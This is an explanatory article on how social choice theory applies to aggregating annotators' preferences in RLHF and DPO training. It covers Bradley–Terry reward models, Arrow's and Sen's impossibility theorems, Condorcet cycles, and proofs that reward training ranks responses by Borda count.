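# Social choice theory and the aggregation of human preferences in AI training

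## How preference training pools many people's judgments

Social choice theory studies how individual preferences combine into collective decisions. Its modern form dates from the 1950s, and its classic subject is the voting rule, which picks a winner from the voters' rankings of all the candidates. The theory bears on AI because developers train language models on the choices of many people, who often disagree, and the training combines those choices into one standard of good behavior. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) list the questions this raises: which people judge, by what criteria, how their judgments are combined, and how those judgments relate to what the people actually prefer.

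A language model first learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text. After this stage, called pre-training, it tends to reproduce whatever the text contained, including harmful and biased passages. Developers therefore train it further on human judgments of its responses, made by annotators. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) describes reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) as the dominant technique for this. Many people now use "RLHF" loosely for a whole family of methods, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) calls preference fine-tuning.

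Leading companies still use such judgments alongside other inputs to training. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic wrote that workers from data platforms help improve its models through "preference selection". Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 5, lists preference data used during reinforcement learning. xAI's *Grok 4.20 model card* (2026) mentions reinforcement learning on both human and synthetic reward signals. Some preference labels come from another language model, which compares responses using written principles. People still have to agree on those principles, so their views have to be combined at an earlier step.

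### From comparisons to a trained model

Preference training uses records of a prompt, two responses and a person's choice between them. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give an example from PRISM, a public dataset of people's judgments on language models. A participant asked who the president of South Africa was. One model replied "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and suggested checking a recent source. The participant preferred the second response. Developers ask for these comparisons because most people find it easier to choose between two answers than to write an ideal one.

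*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, an early and influential case. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt. The researchers split each ranking into all the pairs it implied, so a ranking of nine responses yielded 36 comparisons. This stage used about 33,000 prompts. To save money, the researchers had most comparisons judged by only one contractor each.

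All the comparisons then go into one dataset. Each entry contains the prompt $x$, the preferred response $y_w$ and the rejected response $y_l$. It doesn't record who made the choice, so from this point on one annotator's judgment is interchangeable with any other's.

The next step is to fit a reward model, which gives each response a numerical score $r(x,y)$. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical assumption from 1952. It makes the chance that a person prefers one response to another depend only on the difference between their scores:

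$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

Equal scores imply a chance of one half, and the chance approaches one as the gap grows. Developers choose the scores that make the recorded choices most probable, which means minimizing the Bradley–Terry loss over the dataset $\mathcal{D}$:

$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\sum_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\,\in\,\mathcal{D}} \log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big).$$

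A comparison adds little to the loss when the preferred response already scores much higher than the other, and a great deal when it scores much lower. Liu and colleagues point out that adding the same amount to every score leaves the fit unchanged, so only the differences between scores are meaningful.

In the last step the language model trains against these scores. Seen as a probability distribution over responses to each prompt, the model is a policy, written $\pi$. Training looks for the policy that solves

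$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

The first term is the average score of the policy's responses. The second is the KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It keeps the policy close to the reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ from which this stage of training began, and $\beta$ sets how closely. Without the penalty, the policy could drift toward odd text that scores well, because the reward model is reliable only for responses like those the annotators saw. In the ideal case, the new probability of a response is proportional to its old probability times $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$.

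In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) rearranged that formula to express a response's score as $\beta$ times the logarithm of the ratio of its new probability to its old one, plus a term that cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared. Their method, direct preference optimization (DPO), puts this expression into the Bradley–Terry loss and trains the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model.

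DPO removes the need to train a separate reward model but keeps the pooled data and the assumption about how people choose. Developers can also reuse a finished reward model. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an openly published training recipe, uses no new annotation in its RLHF stage and takes its scores from an existing public reward model. The way that reward model's makers handled conflicting judgments therefore carries over to a new language model, whose developers may never have dealt with the people who made those judgments.

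### Why disagreement makes the fit a collective decision

Suppose 100 annotators compare responses A and B, and 60 choose A. The Bradley–Terry loss is lowest when A's score exceeds B's by $\log(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41. Two quite different populations could produce the same data, and therefore the same fitted gap. All 100 people might think A is slightly better but, through haste or wavering, each pick it only 60% of the time. Or 60 people might firmly prefer A while the other 40 firmly prefer B.

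The Bradley–Terry model describes only the first population. Conitzer and colleagues note that RLHF methods assume a single true reward function, which human choices reflect apart from noise. Under that assumption, fitting the model estimates the shared reward function, much as averaging many thermometer readings estimates one temperature. If the annotators are instead like the second population, there is no common opinion to estimate, and the same calculation settles a dispute between two groups. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, concludes that where annotators genuinely disagree, fitting a reward model aggregates their preferences, whether or not anyone intended it to.

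Training the policy can turn a modest majority among annotators into near-uniform behavior if the penalty for departing from the reference model is weak. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer response A to response B, and the reference model produces the two equally often. With a penalty weight of $\beta = 1$, the ideal trained policy also gives A 60% of the time. With $\beta = 0.1$, it gives A about 98% of the time.

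Early projects offer some support for the view that disagreement among annotators is noise. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) had people compare summaries of the same text. Annotators agreed with one another 72% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Taking the most common label from three annotators raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%, as expected if individual mistakes were canceling out. The researchers agreed among themselves about 65% of the time on the hardest comparisons and about 95% of the time on those they had discussed. Discussion may have exposed mistakes, but it may also have led some researchers to defer to others.

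The InstructGPT contractors agreed with one another at nearly the same rate, 72.6%. Ouyang and colleagues also divided them into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time, and tested the models on the fifth. Accuracy was 69.6% for the group left out and 72.4% for the groups in the training data, so the models predicted new contractors' preferences almost as well. However, all the contractors had passed a screening test that partly measured their agreement with the researchers, so this result is weak evidence of how well the models would predict the public's preferences.

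Later work points to other causes of disagreement. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, sorted the disagreements in human-labeled datasets into ten categories and found that most came from factors such as vague tasks or differences over the style of a response. If a prompt doesn't specify how long the answer should be, an annotator who wants two lines and one who wants two pages can both be right. The study also found that standard Bradley–Terry reward models don't account for these disagreements. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) adds differences in values as a cause, and stresses that the way a pipeline combines labels determines which interpretations of a prompt make it into training. According to *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), some labels reflect no settled preference, because annotators have to choose a response even when they don't have one.

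The outcome also depends on who takes part. Ouyang and colleagues reported that their contractors were mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia. The researchers wrote the instructions and answered questions about hard cases. OpenAI's customers supplied most of the prompts, and those customers came from a waiting list that began with OpenAI employees. The researchers doubted that the average annotator's preference is always the right target, and suggested giving more weight to members of a minority group when a text particularly affects that group, which would be a different voting rule.

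### One profile, two winners

*Differential Voting* (2026) asks which aggregation rule RLHF carries out. Answering this with social choice theory means treating the responses to a prompt as candidates and the annotators as voters. The full list of the annotators' preferences over the responses is called a profile.

For example, a prompt might ask about a risky but legal hobby. Response A is a full answer, response B is an answer with warnings, and response C is a refusal. Sixty percent of the annotators rank A over B over C. The other 40 percent think the full answer is irresponsible and rank B over C over A. The table shows the share of annotators who prefer each row's response to each column's.

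| | over A | over B | over C | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | – | 60% | 60% | 0.6 |
| **B** | 40% | – | 100% | 0.7 |
| **C** | 40% | 0% | – | 0.2 |

If a majority prefers response A to response B, and a majority prefers A to response C, then a rule that follows majority preference picks A from the three responses. A response that wins every such pairwise vote is called a Condorcet winner, after the eighteenth-century French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet.

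A response's Borda score, named for Condorcet's contemporary Jean-Charles de Borda, is the share of people who prefer it to each rival, averaged over all rivals. B's score is the average of 40% and 100%, or 70%. A scores 60% and C scores 20%, so a rule that follows Borda scores picks B.

Both choices have a sensible defense. Picking B overrules the 60% of annotators who prefer A to B. Picking A gives the other 40% the response they like least, even though nobody ranked B last. B's advantage depends on the presence of C. If the developer had never sampled a refusal, annotators would still have split 60/40 between A and B, but the scores would have been 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B, and the two rules would have agreed.

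Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that standard reward training in RLHF ranks options as the Borda count does, at least under ideal conditions. Conitzer and colleagues give a profile of 23 voters and three candidates in which three well-known voting rules each put a different candidate first. No candidate in that profile wins all its pairwise votes, so the advice to choose the Condorcet winner can't be followed.

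### What each kind of evidence can show

Halpern and colleagues emphasize two differences between training and an election. First, annotators compare only a small fraction of the possible responses, so a reward model has to generalize to responses, prompts and people outside the data. Second, the outcome that matters is the policy's behavior, which can be poor even when the reward model's scores satisfy every criterion for a good voting rule.

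A theorem can establish exactly which response a method favors for a given preference profile, and whether any method could do better. It holds under its assumptions, which often include complete comparisons, and it doesn't show whether real annotators disagree in the way the profile describes. Training experiments test whether a predicted effect still appears with limited data and an actual neural network, but only for the models and groups of people that the experimenters chose. Researchers have to study the annotators themselves to learn why labels conflict and whether people give the same answer twice.

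Public consultations can reach people whom no labeling company would hire and record which principles they endorse, but they do not establish how a model trained on those principles will behave. Votes from deployed systems, such as leaderboards where users compare two models' responses, are numerous and come from real use, but the voters select themselves and may not resemble everyone the model affects. Philosophical argument addresses questions that counting votes cannot settle, such as whether preferences are the right thing to aggregate and whether alignment is a social choice problem at all.

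## Theorems on what no aggregation rule can do

Majority rule and the Borda count picked different responses in the 60/40 example, but sometimes majority rule can't pick any response. Suppose 45% of annotators rank A over B over C, 35% rank B over C over A, and 20% rank C over A over B.

| Majority preference | Who holds it | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 45% + 20% | 65% |
| B over C | 45% + 35% | 80% |
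| C over A | 35% + 20% | 55% |

Each annotator's ranking is consistent, yet the majority preferences form a loop, called a Condorcet cycle. Whichever response a developer chooses, most annotators prefer a particular other response.

No reward model can reproduce these majorities, because A would have to score higher than B, B higher than C, and C higher than A. To match the three shares exactly, a Bradley–Terry model would need score gaps of 0.62 between A and B, 1.39 between B and C, and 0.20 between C and A. These gaps add up to 2.21, but for any set of scores they must add up to zero.

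### Arrow's theorem

In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that replacing majority rule with another rule doesn't solve the problem. His theorem covers every rule $F$ that turns a profile of individual rankings $\succ_1,\dots,\succ_n$ into one collective ranking $\succsim$, where $x \succ y$ means that $x$ ranks strictly above $y$. *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition* (Maskin, 2025) formally states the theorem's five conditions.

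| Condition | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted domain | The rule gives a result for every possible profile. | $F(\succ_1,\dots,\succ_n)$ exists for all rankings $\succ_1,\dots,\succ_n$ |
| Ordering | The result compares every pair and contains no circles. | $x \succsim y$ or $y \succsim x$; if $x \succsim y$ and $y \succsim z$, then $x \succsim z$ |
| Pareto | If everyone prefers $x$ to $y$, then $x$ ranks above $y$. | if $x \succ_i y$ for all $i$, then $x \succ y$ |
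| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | The collective order of $x$ and $y$ depends only on how each person orders $x$ and $y$. | if $x \succ_i y \Leftrightarrow x \succ'_i y$ for all $i$, then $x \succsim y \Leftrightarrow x \succsim' y$ |
| Nondictatorship | No single person always gets their way. | no $i$ exists such that $x \succ_i y$ implies $x \succ y$ for all $x, y$ and all profiles |

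No rule meets all five conditions when there are three or more responses and a finite number of people. *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (2021) states the equivalent result that the rules satisfying Pareto and independence are exactly the dictatorships.

Majority rule fails the ordering condition, as the cycle shows. The Borda count fails independence. In the 60/40 example, B beats A only because the refusal, C, is present. Arrow's condition compares profiles over a fixed set of responses, so Maskin treats an absent candidate as one that everyone ranks last. If everyone ranks C last, A has a Borda score of 0.8 and B has 0.7. If the 40% who dislike the full answer then move C above A, A's score drops to 0.6 while B's stays at 0.7, even though nobody has changed their mind about A and B.

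The standard proof starts with a decisive group and shrinks it to one member. A group is decisive for $x$ over $y$ if $x$ ranks above $y$ in the collective ranking whenever everyone in the group prefers $x$ to $y$. The Pareto condition makes the group of all annotators decisive for every pair.

A group that is decisive for one pair of alternatives is decisive for every pair. Suppose a group $G$ is decisive for $x$ over $y$, meaning that the collective ranking puts $x$ above $y$ when everyone in $G$ does, even if everyone else disagrees. Let everyone in $G$ rank $x$ over $y$ over $z$, and let everyone else put $y$ above both $x$ and $z$. Collectively, $x$ ranks above $y$ because $G$ is decisive, and $y$ ranks above $z$ because everyone agrees, so $x$ ranks above $z$. The people outside $G$ could have ordered $x$ and $z$ either way. Independence means that the collective ranking of $x$ and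 $z$ depends only on how individuals rank those two, so $G$ is decisive for $x$ over $z$. Similar steps show that $G$ is decisive for every other pair.

Now split a decisive group into two parts, $G_1$ and $G_2$, with these rankings:

- $G_1$: $x$ over $y$ over $z$
- $G_2$: $y$ over $z$ over $x$
- everyone else: $z$ over $x$ over $y$

These are the three rankings of a Condorcet cycle. $G_1$ and $G_2$ together form a decisive group and both prefer $y$ to $z$, so $y$ ranks above $z$ collectively. If $x$ also ranks above $z$, then $G_1$ has overruled everyone else on that pair, which makes it decisive on every pair. If $x$ does not rank above $z$, then $y$ must rank above $x$, which only $G_2$ wanted, so $G_2$ is decisive. Either way, a smaller group is decisive. Repeating the split eventually leaves a decisive group of one person, a dictator.

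Arrow's theorem applies directly to reward models because their fitted scores always form a complete ranking without cycles, and the loss treats all annotators alike, so none is a dictator. Reward training must therefore violate either Pareto or independence for some sets of annotator preferences, even with unlimited data. Under ideal conditions, it ranks responses as the Borda count does and so violates independence.

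### Sen's paradox and individual rights

In 1970 the economist Amartya Sen showed, without assuming independence, that no rule can at once choose at least one option for every profile, respect unanimous preferences, and give at least two people a small private sphere. Within that sphere, a person's own preference decides, so if a pair $(x, y)$ belongs to person $i$ and $x \succ_i y$, the rule may not choose $y$.

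Sen's example has two people, Prude and Lewd, and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. Prude would like nobody to read it, but would rather read it than let Lewd read it. Lewd would most like Prude to read it, but would rather read it than have nobody read it. Prude's right to decide about Prude's own reading excludes "Prude reads it", since Prude prefers that nobody does. Lewd's corresponding right excludes "nobody reads it". Both prefer Prude reading it to Lewd reading it, so the Pareto condition excludes "Lewd reads it", and no option remains. The conflict arises because each has strong views about the other's reading.

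### What follows for AI policy

Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, applied both theorems to RLHF. Mishra concluded from Arrow's theorem that no unique voting rule exists for training AI democratically, and from Sen's that RLHF cannot respect the private ethical preferences of more than one annotator. Mishra recommends that developers publish their voting rule in each model's documentation and build models for particular groups instead of one model aligned with everybody.

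The claim about uniqueness doesn't follow from Arrow's theorem. Arrow showed that no rule meets all his conditions, but exactly one rule can meet a slightly weaker set. Disclosure is still a sensible recommendation because reasonable rules can disagree, as they do on the 23-voter profile from Conitzer and colleagues. Mishra's illustration shows how easily the rule becomes unclear. It divides voters into groups of 30%, 45% and 25%, and Mishra reports that majority rule selects the second response. However, 55% of those voters prefer the first response to the second, and the majority preferences form a cycle.

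Mishra's version of Sen's paradox also needs correcting. Two annotators judge three statements: that a political party is fascist (1), that it is not (2), and that the matter is complicated (3). One ranks them 3, 1, 2 and the other 2, 3, 1. Respecting their rights puts 2 above 3 and 3 above 1. This order is consistent with every unanimous preference, so statement 2 wins and there is no paradox. A contradiction would require the second annotator to rank them 1, 2, 3.

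Sen's theorem still holds, but it implies less than Mishra concludes. A developer can let millions of users each decide how a model talks in their own conversations if it ignores what they think about other people's conversations, even when they all agree. This gives up the Pareto condition, which many people would consider a fair trade. Building separate models for different groups helps only to the extent that the members of each group agree, since Arrow's theorem applies to any group of two or more people.

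These theorems also may not fit AI alignment well. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) points out that classical results about short lists of options have been hard to apply to alignment because the alternatives there are settings of a model's many parameters. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) notes that classical guarantees typically concern the worst case and ignore how real preferences are distributed. An impossibility theorem needs only one profile of preferences on which a rule fails, and that profile may be rare.

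### How likely cycles are

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, proved that some reward model can match every majority preference exactly when the majorities contain no cycle. They then calculated how likely a cycle is under two assumptions about annotators. Under "impartial culture", each annotator independently draws a ranking at random, with every order equally likely. Under the Luce model, each response $i$ has a weight $\lambda_i$, and an annotator fills first place by a draw in proportion to the weights, then second place from what remains, and so on. The weights must stay within fixed bounds. For $n$ responses and at least three annotators, both assumptions give

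$$P(\text{cycle}) \;\geq\; 1 - c_1 e^{-c_2 n},$$

where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are positive constants. The chance of a cycle approaches certainty as the number of responses grows, while the number of annotators stays fixed. The chance that any response is a Condorcet winner also falls to zero, at a rate of roughly $1/\sqrt{n}$ with three annotators.

Cycles are much less common in small sets of responses. Liu and colleagues found by simulation that, for three responses, about 6% of the possible ways to divide a population among the six rankings produce a cycle. They acknowledge that annotators usually rank only a few responses.

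The Luce result is also weaker evidence about human values than it may seem. In that model, the probability that a random annotator prefers $i$ to $j$ is $\lambda_i/(\lambda_i+\lambda_j)$, which is the Bradley–Terry formula. If the weights differ and a large enough pool of annotators judges a fixed set of responses, the majorities will follow the weights, with no cycle. The cycles arise because a small panel judges a great many responses, and they would appear even in a population that fits the usual training assumption perfectly.

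Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, misdescribe this result as a limit in the number of annotators, but their analysis of the resulting loss is useful. A reward model scores an internal numerical representation of each response. A crude representation treats different responses as identical, which loses information but also hides some conflicts. A richer one exposes comparisons that no single score can fit, and they prove that cycles then keep the training loss above a minimum. In tests on joke ratings, sushi rankings and judgments of chatbot conversations, adding detail reduced the loss from crude representation but increased the loss from forcing preferences into one score. The total was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail. These tests didn't count cycles, however. The loss from using one score is positive whenever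 preferences depart from the Bradley–Terry model, as they do in the 60/40 profile, which has no cycle.

### When only a sample votes

Arrow and Sen assumed that the rule receives everyone's full preferences. *Representative Social Choice* (Qiu, 2024) studies rules that receive only a random sample, where each entry is one person's ranking of the outcomes on one issue. The rule must use this sample to choose a position on every issue at once, and only some combinations of positions are available, just as a language model can learn only some policies.

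For yes-or-no issues the news is good. Choosing the combination that agrees with the most sampled votes comes within $2\epsilon$ of the best available agreement with the whole population, with probability at least $1-\delta$, if the sample size is at least

$$\frac{c}{\epsilon^2}\, V\left(\log V + \log\frac{1}{\epsilon} + \log\frac{1}{\delta}\right).$$

Here $c$ is a constant and $V$ is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, the size of the largest set of issues on which every combination of answers is available. More flexible models therefore need more votes, and halving the error requires at least four times as many votes.

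A large, representative sample does not remove a cycle in the population's majority preferences. Suppose each pair of responses in the 45/35/20 profile is a yes-or-no issue, and only consistent rankings are allowed. The best choice, A over B over C, matches 63% of the population's pairwise preferences on average, but it contradicts the 55% who prefer C to A.

Qiu proved that Arrow's problem returns in a probabilistic form when issues have three or more outcomes. No rule can satisfy Pareto and independence with high probability and also settle on a definite order for every pair that isn't tied. Limiting the available combinations may sometimes make such a rule possible. Qiu calls an order of two outcomes privileged if every available combination with the reverse order remains available after the two are swapped. No such rule exists if the privileged orders on at least one issue form a loop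 of three or more outcomes. Qiu showed that a suitable rule exists in some cases without such loops, but not that one always does. Qiu suggests that language models' built-in tendencies create privileged orders, but nobody has measured whether those orders form loops.

### Ways out and what they cost

Majority rule works well if preferences have enough structure. For example, majorities never cycle if the responses lie on a line from permissive to cautious and each person likes a response less the further it is from their favorite. The 60/40 profile fits this pattern, with the answer that includes warnings in the middle. The 45/35/20 profile doesn't, because each of its responses is somebody's last choice, and a response in the middle of the line can't be anyone's last choice. Developers can't count on such a line, because responses also differ in length, tone and accuracy. Even with such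 a line, majority rule doesn't account for how strongly the minority objects.

A model can also vary its answers. Conitzer and colleagues suggest that always giving the same reply to a controversial question may be unfair. The simplest method is to draw one annotator at random and adopt that person's ranking. In the 45/35/20 profile, this puts A above B 65% of the time, regardless of how annotators rank C, and it never overrules a unanimous preference. But it also produces C 20% of the time, although 80% of annotators prefer B to C. Maximal lotteries are more selective. They choose a distribution that no other distribution beats on average in pairwise votes. With any of these methods, two users may get different answers to the same question, which is hard to defend when the question is about a drug dose.

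Arrow's framework uses only rankings, so it excludes information about how much people like each response. If people report this as utilities in units that are comparable from one person to another, a developer can add them up and choose the response with the highest total. Maskin objects that no known experiment verifies such reports. Offering people gambles reveals their attitude to risk rather than the strength of their preferences. People also have more reason to exaggerate utilities than to misreport rankings. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem shows that ranking-based rules can reward misreporting when there are three or more possible winners, but with utility reports people have a reason to exaggerate even when there are only two.

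Conitzer and colleagues describe weakening independence as the general lesson of the research that followed Arrow, at least for rules based on rankings. Maskin proposes letting the collective order of $x$ and $y$ also depend on how many other options each person ranks between them. If someone ranks $z$ between $x$ and $y$, the expected gap between that person's utilities for $x$ and $y$ is larger than if $z$ lies outside the pair. In the 60/40 profile, the minority ranks the refusal between B and A, which is some evidence that it strongly dislikes A. The modified condition allows this evidence to change the winner.

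Maskin proved that the Borda count is the only rule that meets this condition together with unrestricted domain and five milder requirements:

- It treats all people alike.
- It treats all options alike.
- Raising an option in someone's ranking never hurts it, and can break a tie in its favor.
- If separate groups all arrive at the same strict ranking, its top option also wins when they combine.
- The result does not jump when the shares of voters change very slightly.

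The proof assumes a continuum of voters. Barokas and Nitzan (2025), in *Borda rule and arrow's independence condition in finite societies*, extended it to finite groups by also requiring that small changes in preferences not matter too much. *Good election rules with more than three candidates are Borda* (2024) also gives a version for finitely many voters. With three candidates, however, Gendler (2024), in *Non-Borda elections under relaxed IIA conditions*, constructed rules that meet the modified condition and other sensible criteria but are far from Borda.

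Maskin also argues that the modified condition is strong enough to prevent spoilers, meaning candidates who lose but change the winner. Whether it does depends on the definition, because Maskin counts only candidates who change the winner by moving from the bottom to the top of some voters' rankings. *An extension of May's Theorem to three alternatives* (2023) uses a different condition, "near immunity to spoilers", which the Borda count violates with three candidates. The refusal in the 60/40 profile is a spoiler in the ordinary sense, since it loses but changes the winner.

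The inference about strength of preference is also fragile in AI training. It depends on the observer having no prior reason to think any two options are more alike than any others. A developer who samples responses from a model may get ten nearly identical refusals. If annotators rank all ten where they ranked the original refusal, B's Borda score rises from 0.70 to about 0.95, while A's stays at 0.60. The gap more than triples, although nobody's feelings about A or B have changed.

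## Proofs that standard reward training ranks answers by Borda count

A short proof shows that, under certain assumptions, reward training ranks responses by Borda count. Actual training departs from each of these assumptions to some degree.

### The theorem and its proof

Take one prompt and a finite set of $n$ responses, and let $p(y \succ z)$ be the share of the population that prefers response $y$ to response $z$. Assume that the developer knows this share for every pair, that every pair counts equally, and that the reward model can give each response any score without affecting the others. The Bradley–Terry loss is then

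$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\sum_{y \neq z} p(y \succ z)\, \log \sigma\big(r(y) - r(z)\big).$$

If finite scores $r^*$ minimize this loss, then for any two responses

$$r^*(y) > r^*(y') \iff \text{Borda}(y) > \text{Borda}(y').$$

At the minimum, a small change to any one score leaves the loss flat. Changing $r(y)$ affects only the pairs that include $y$, and each such pair contributes a slope of $\sigma(r(y)-r(z)) - p(y \succ z)$, which is the predicted share minus the actual share. These slopes must add up to zero, so

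$$\sum_{z \neq y} \sigma\big(r^*(y) - r^*(z)\big) \;=\; \sum_{z \neq y} p(y \succ z) \;=\; (n-1)\,\text{Borda}(y).$$

The fitted model therefore reproduces every response's average win rate exactly, even when it is wrong about individual pairs. Adding $\sigma(0) = \tfrac12$ to both sides, as if $y$ also tied with itself, turns the left side into $f(r^*(y))$, where $f(t) = \sum_z \sigma(t - r^*(z))$ and the sum is over all $n$ responses. This function is the same for every response and always increases with $t$, so one response has a higher fitted score than another exactly when it has a higher Borda score.

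In the 60/40 example, the fitted scores are about 0 for A (the full answer), 0.31 for B (the answer with warnings) and −1.24 for C (the refusal).

| Preference | Actual share | Share the fitted model predicts |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 42% |
| A over C | 60% | 78% |
| B over C | 100% | 82% |

The model's two predictions for A average 60% and its two for B average 70%, matching their Borda scores. But the model predicts that 58% of people prefer B to A, when only 40% do. More data would not correct this, because the calculation already uses the exact share of people who hold each preference. A single reward scale cannot fit all three pairs exactly, so minimizing the loss spreads the error among them.

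The loss doesn't always reach a minimum at finite scores. If everyone prefers each response in one group to each response in another, the loss keeps falling as the gap between the two groups' scores widens. A small penalty on large scores solves this, and Siththaranjan and colleagues included one in their proof of the theorem.

The assumption that all pairs count equally matters more in practice. Halpern and colleagues state the theorem for responses that a developer samples with unequal frequencies, so each rival counts in proportion to how often it is sampled. Suppose the developer's model writes A and B 40% of the time each and C 20% of the time. If a response compared with itself counts as a tie, A and B both score 0.56. If C is rarer than that, and A and B remain equally common, A wins. The sampling frequencies can thus change the winner even if annotators' preferences stay the same.

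The remaining assumption is that each response's score can be set independently of the others. This fails in every real reward model, because the same parameters produce all the scores. The failure can do more damage than a change of voting rule. For example, the model may score one response above another even when everyone prefers the second.

### From chess tournaments to language models

In 1929 the mathematician Ernst Zermelo devised what is now called the Bradley–Terry model and applied it to the 1924 New York chess tournament, as *Extreme Score Distributions in Countable-Outcome Round-Robin Tournaments of Equally Strong Players* (2026) recounts. Bradley and Terry rediscovered the model in 1952, as did Ford in 1957. Zermelo's procedure for computing the scores is still the standard one, according to *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons* (2022).

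If every player meets every other equally often, the fitted strengths rank the players in the same order as their win–loss records. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* calls this a familiar result. Halpern and colleagues found the key equation in Zermelo's paper and in several later ones, all of which assumed that each player had a single underlying strength. They credit *Relationships between Borda voting and Zermelo ranking* (Anderson, Dandurova and colleagues, 2009) with the version closest to the modern theorem. In 2023, Siththaranjan and colleagues restated the result for RLHF, where the comparisons may come from people who disagree.

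Their Borda score is an average of pairwise shares. *An axiomatic characterization of the Borda mean rule* notes that it always agrees, up to a change of scale, with the points system that voters know. With three candidates, that system gives two points for a first place, one for a second and none for a third. For every 100 annotators in the 60/40 example, A gets 120 points, B gets 140 and C gets 40. Dividing by 200 gives 0.6, 0.7 and 0.2, the same scores as before.

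Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that Borda count is the only system of points for ranks that can be computed from pairwise shares alone. Suppose one annotator ranks X over Y over Z and another ranks Z over Y over X. Every pair splits evenly, as it would if the rankings were Y over X over Z and Z over X over Y. But the first choices differ, so a developer who has only the shares cannot tell which responses have the most first places.

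### From scores to behavior

Training with a KL penalty multiplies each response's original probability by a factor that increases with its Borda score. The final probabilities may not follow the Borda order, because they also depend on the original probabilities.

If the reference model in the 60/40 example produces the three responses equally often, training with a penalty weight of $\beta = 1$ gives a policy that produces B 51% of the time, A 38% and C 11%. With $\beta = 0.1$, it produces B about 95% of the time. But if the reference model produces A 80% of the time, B 15% and C 5%, the policy trained with $\beta = 1$ still produces A 79% of the time, and B becomes more likely than A only with a smaller $\beta$. With no penalty, the policy always produces the response with the highest Borda score, which *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) calls the maximal Borda rule.

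*Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) describes how DPO applies the same Bradley–Terry loss to scores implied by the policy's own probabilities. If training could adjust every response's probability freely, the proof above would apply unchanged, and DPO would raise or lower probabilities in Borda order. But a real policy computes all its probabilities from shared parameters, so the scores are still restricted even though DPO doesn't use a separate reward model.

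### Majority labels produce a different rule

Some developers collect several judgments of each pair of answers and keep only the majority's choice, which changes the voting rule. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent alignment projects do this, treating the size of the majority as noise.

After it, every share is 0 or 1, apart from ties. A response's average share is then the fraction of its rivals that it beats by majority vote. This is its Copeland score, so the same theorem now shows that the reward model follows the Copeland rule. In the 60/40 example, A beats both rivals and scores 1, B scores 0.5 and C scores 0. A wins, where the original labels would have made B the winner. (The fit needs the penalty on large scores here, since the cleaned labels contain no disagreement to keep the gaps finite.)

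The Copeland rule always picks a Condorcet winner if there is one, but it is less informative when majorities form a cycle. In the 45/35/20 profile, each response wins one contest and loses one, so all three get the same fitted score, even though 80% of annotators prefer B to C. The Borda scores of A, B and C in this profile are 0.55, 0.575 and 0.375.

The winner can also depend on how many annotators judge each pair. If a random panel of three labels each comparison in the 60/40 example, a majority of the panel prefers A to B about 65% of the time. B still wins, with an average share of 0.68 against A's 0.65. With panels of five, A wins by 0.68 to 0.66. In this example, a developer who increased the panel from three to five to improve label quality would change the winner from B, which includes warnings, to A, which doesn't. With one annotator per comparison, as in most of the InstructGPT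 data, the Borda result applies.

Developers can also choose a rule by changing the loss. An and Du describe smooth losses that approximate either the Copeland rule or the Kemeny rule, which selects the ranking that contradicts the fewest pairwise judgments. The approximation becomes exact only as the smoothing approaches zero, and the exact rules have sudden jumps that make training by small adjustments difficult.

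### When Borda order matches average utility

Many people would judge a policy by its welfare, meaning the average utility it gives the population. A random person's utility for response $y$ can be written as $\bar u(y) + \epsilon(y)$, where $\bar u(y)$ is the population average and $\epsilon(y)$ is that person's deviation from it. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that the Borda order matches the order by average utility if the deviations are independent across responses and identically distributed, and if their distribution meets a mild condition that rules out gaps around zero.

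If the deviations follow the same pattern for every response, raising a response's average shifts its whole distribution upward and improves its chances against every other response. Normally distributed errors of judgment would satisfy this condition, so reward training does well at its original task of finding a shared opinion in noisy data.

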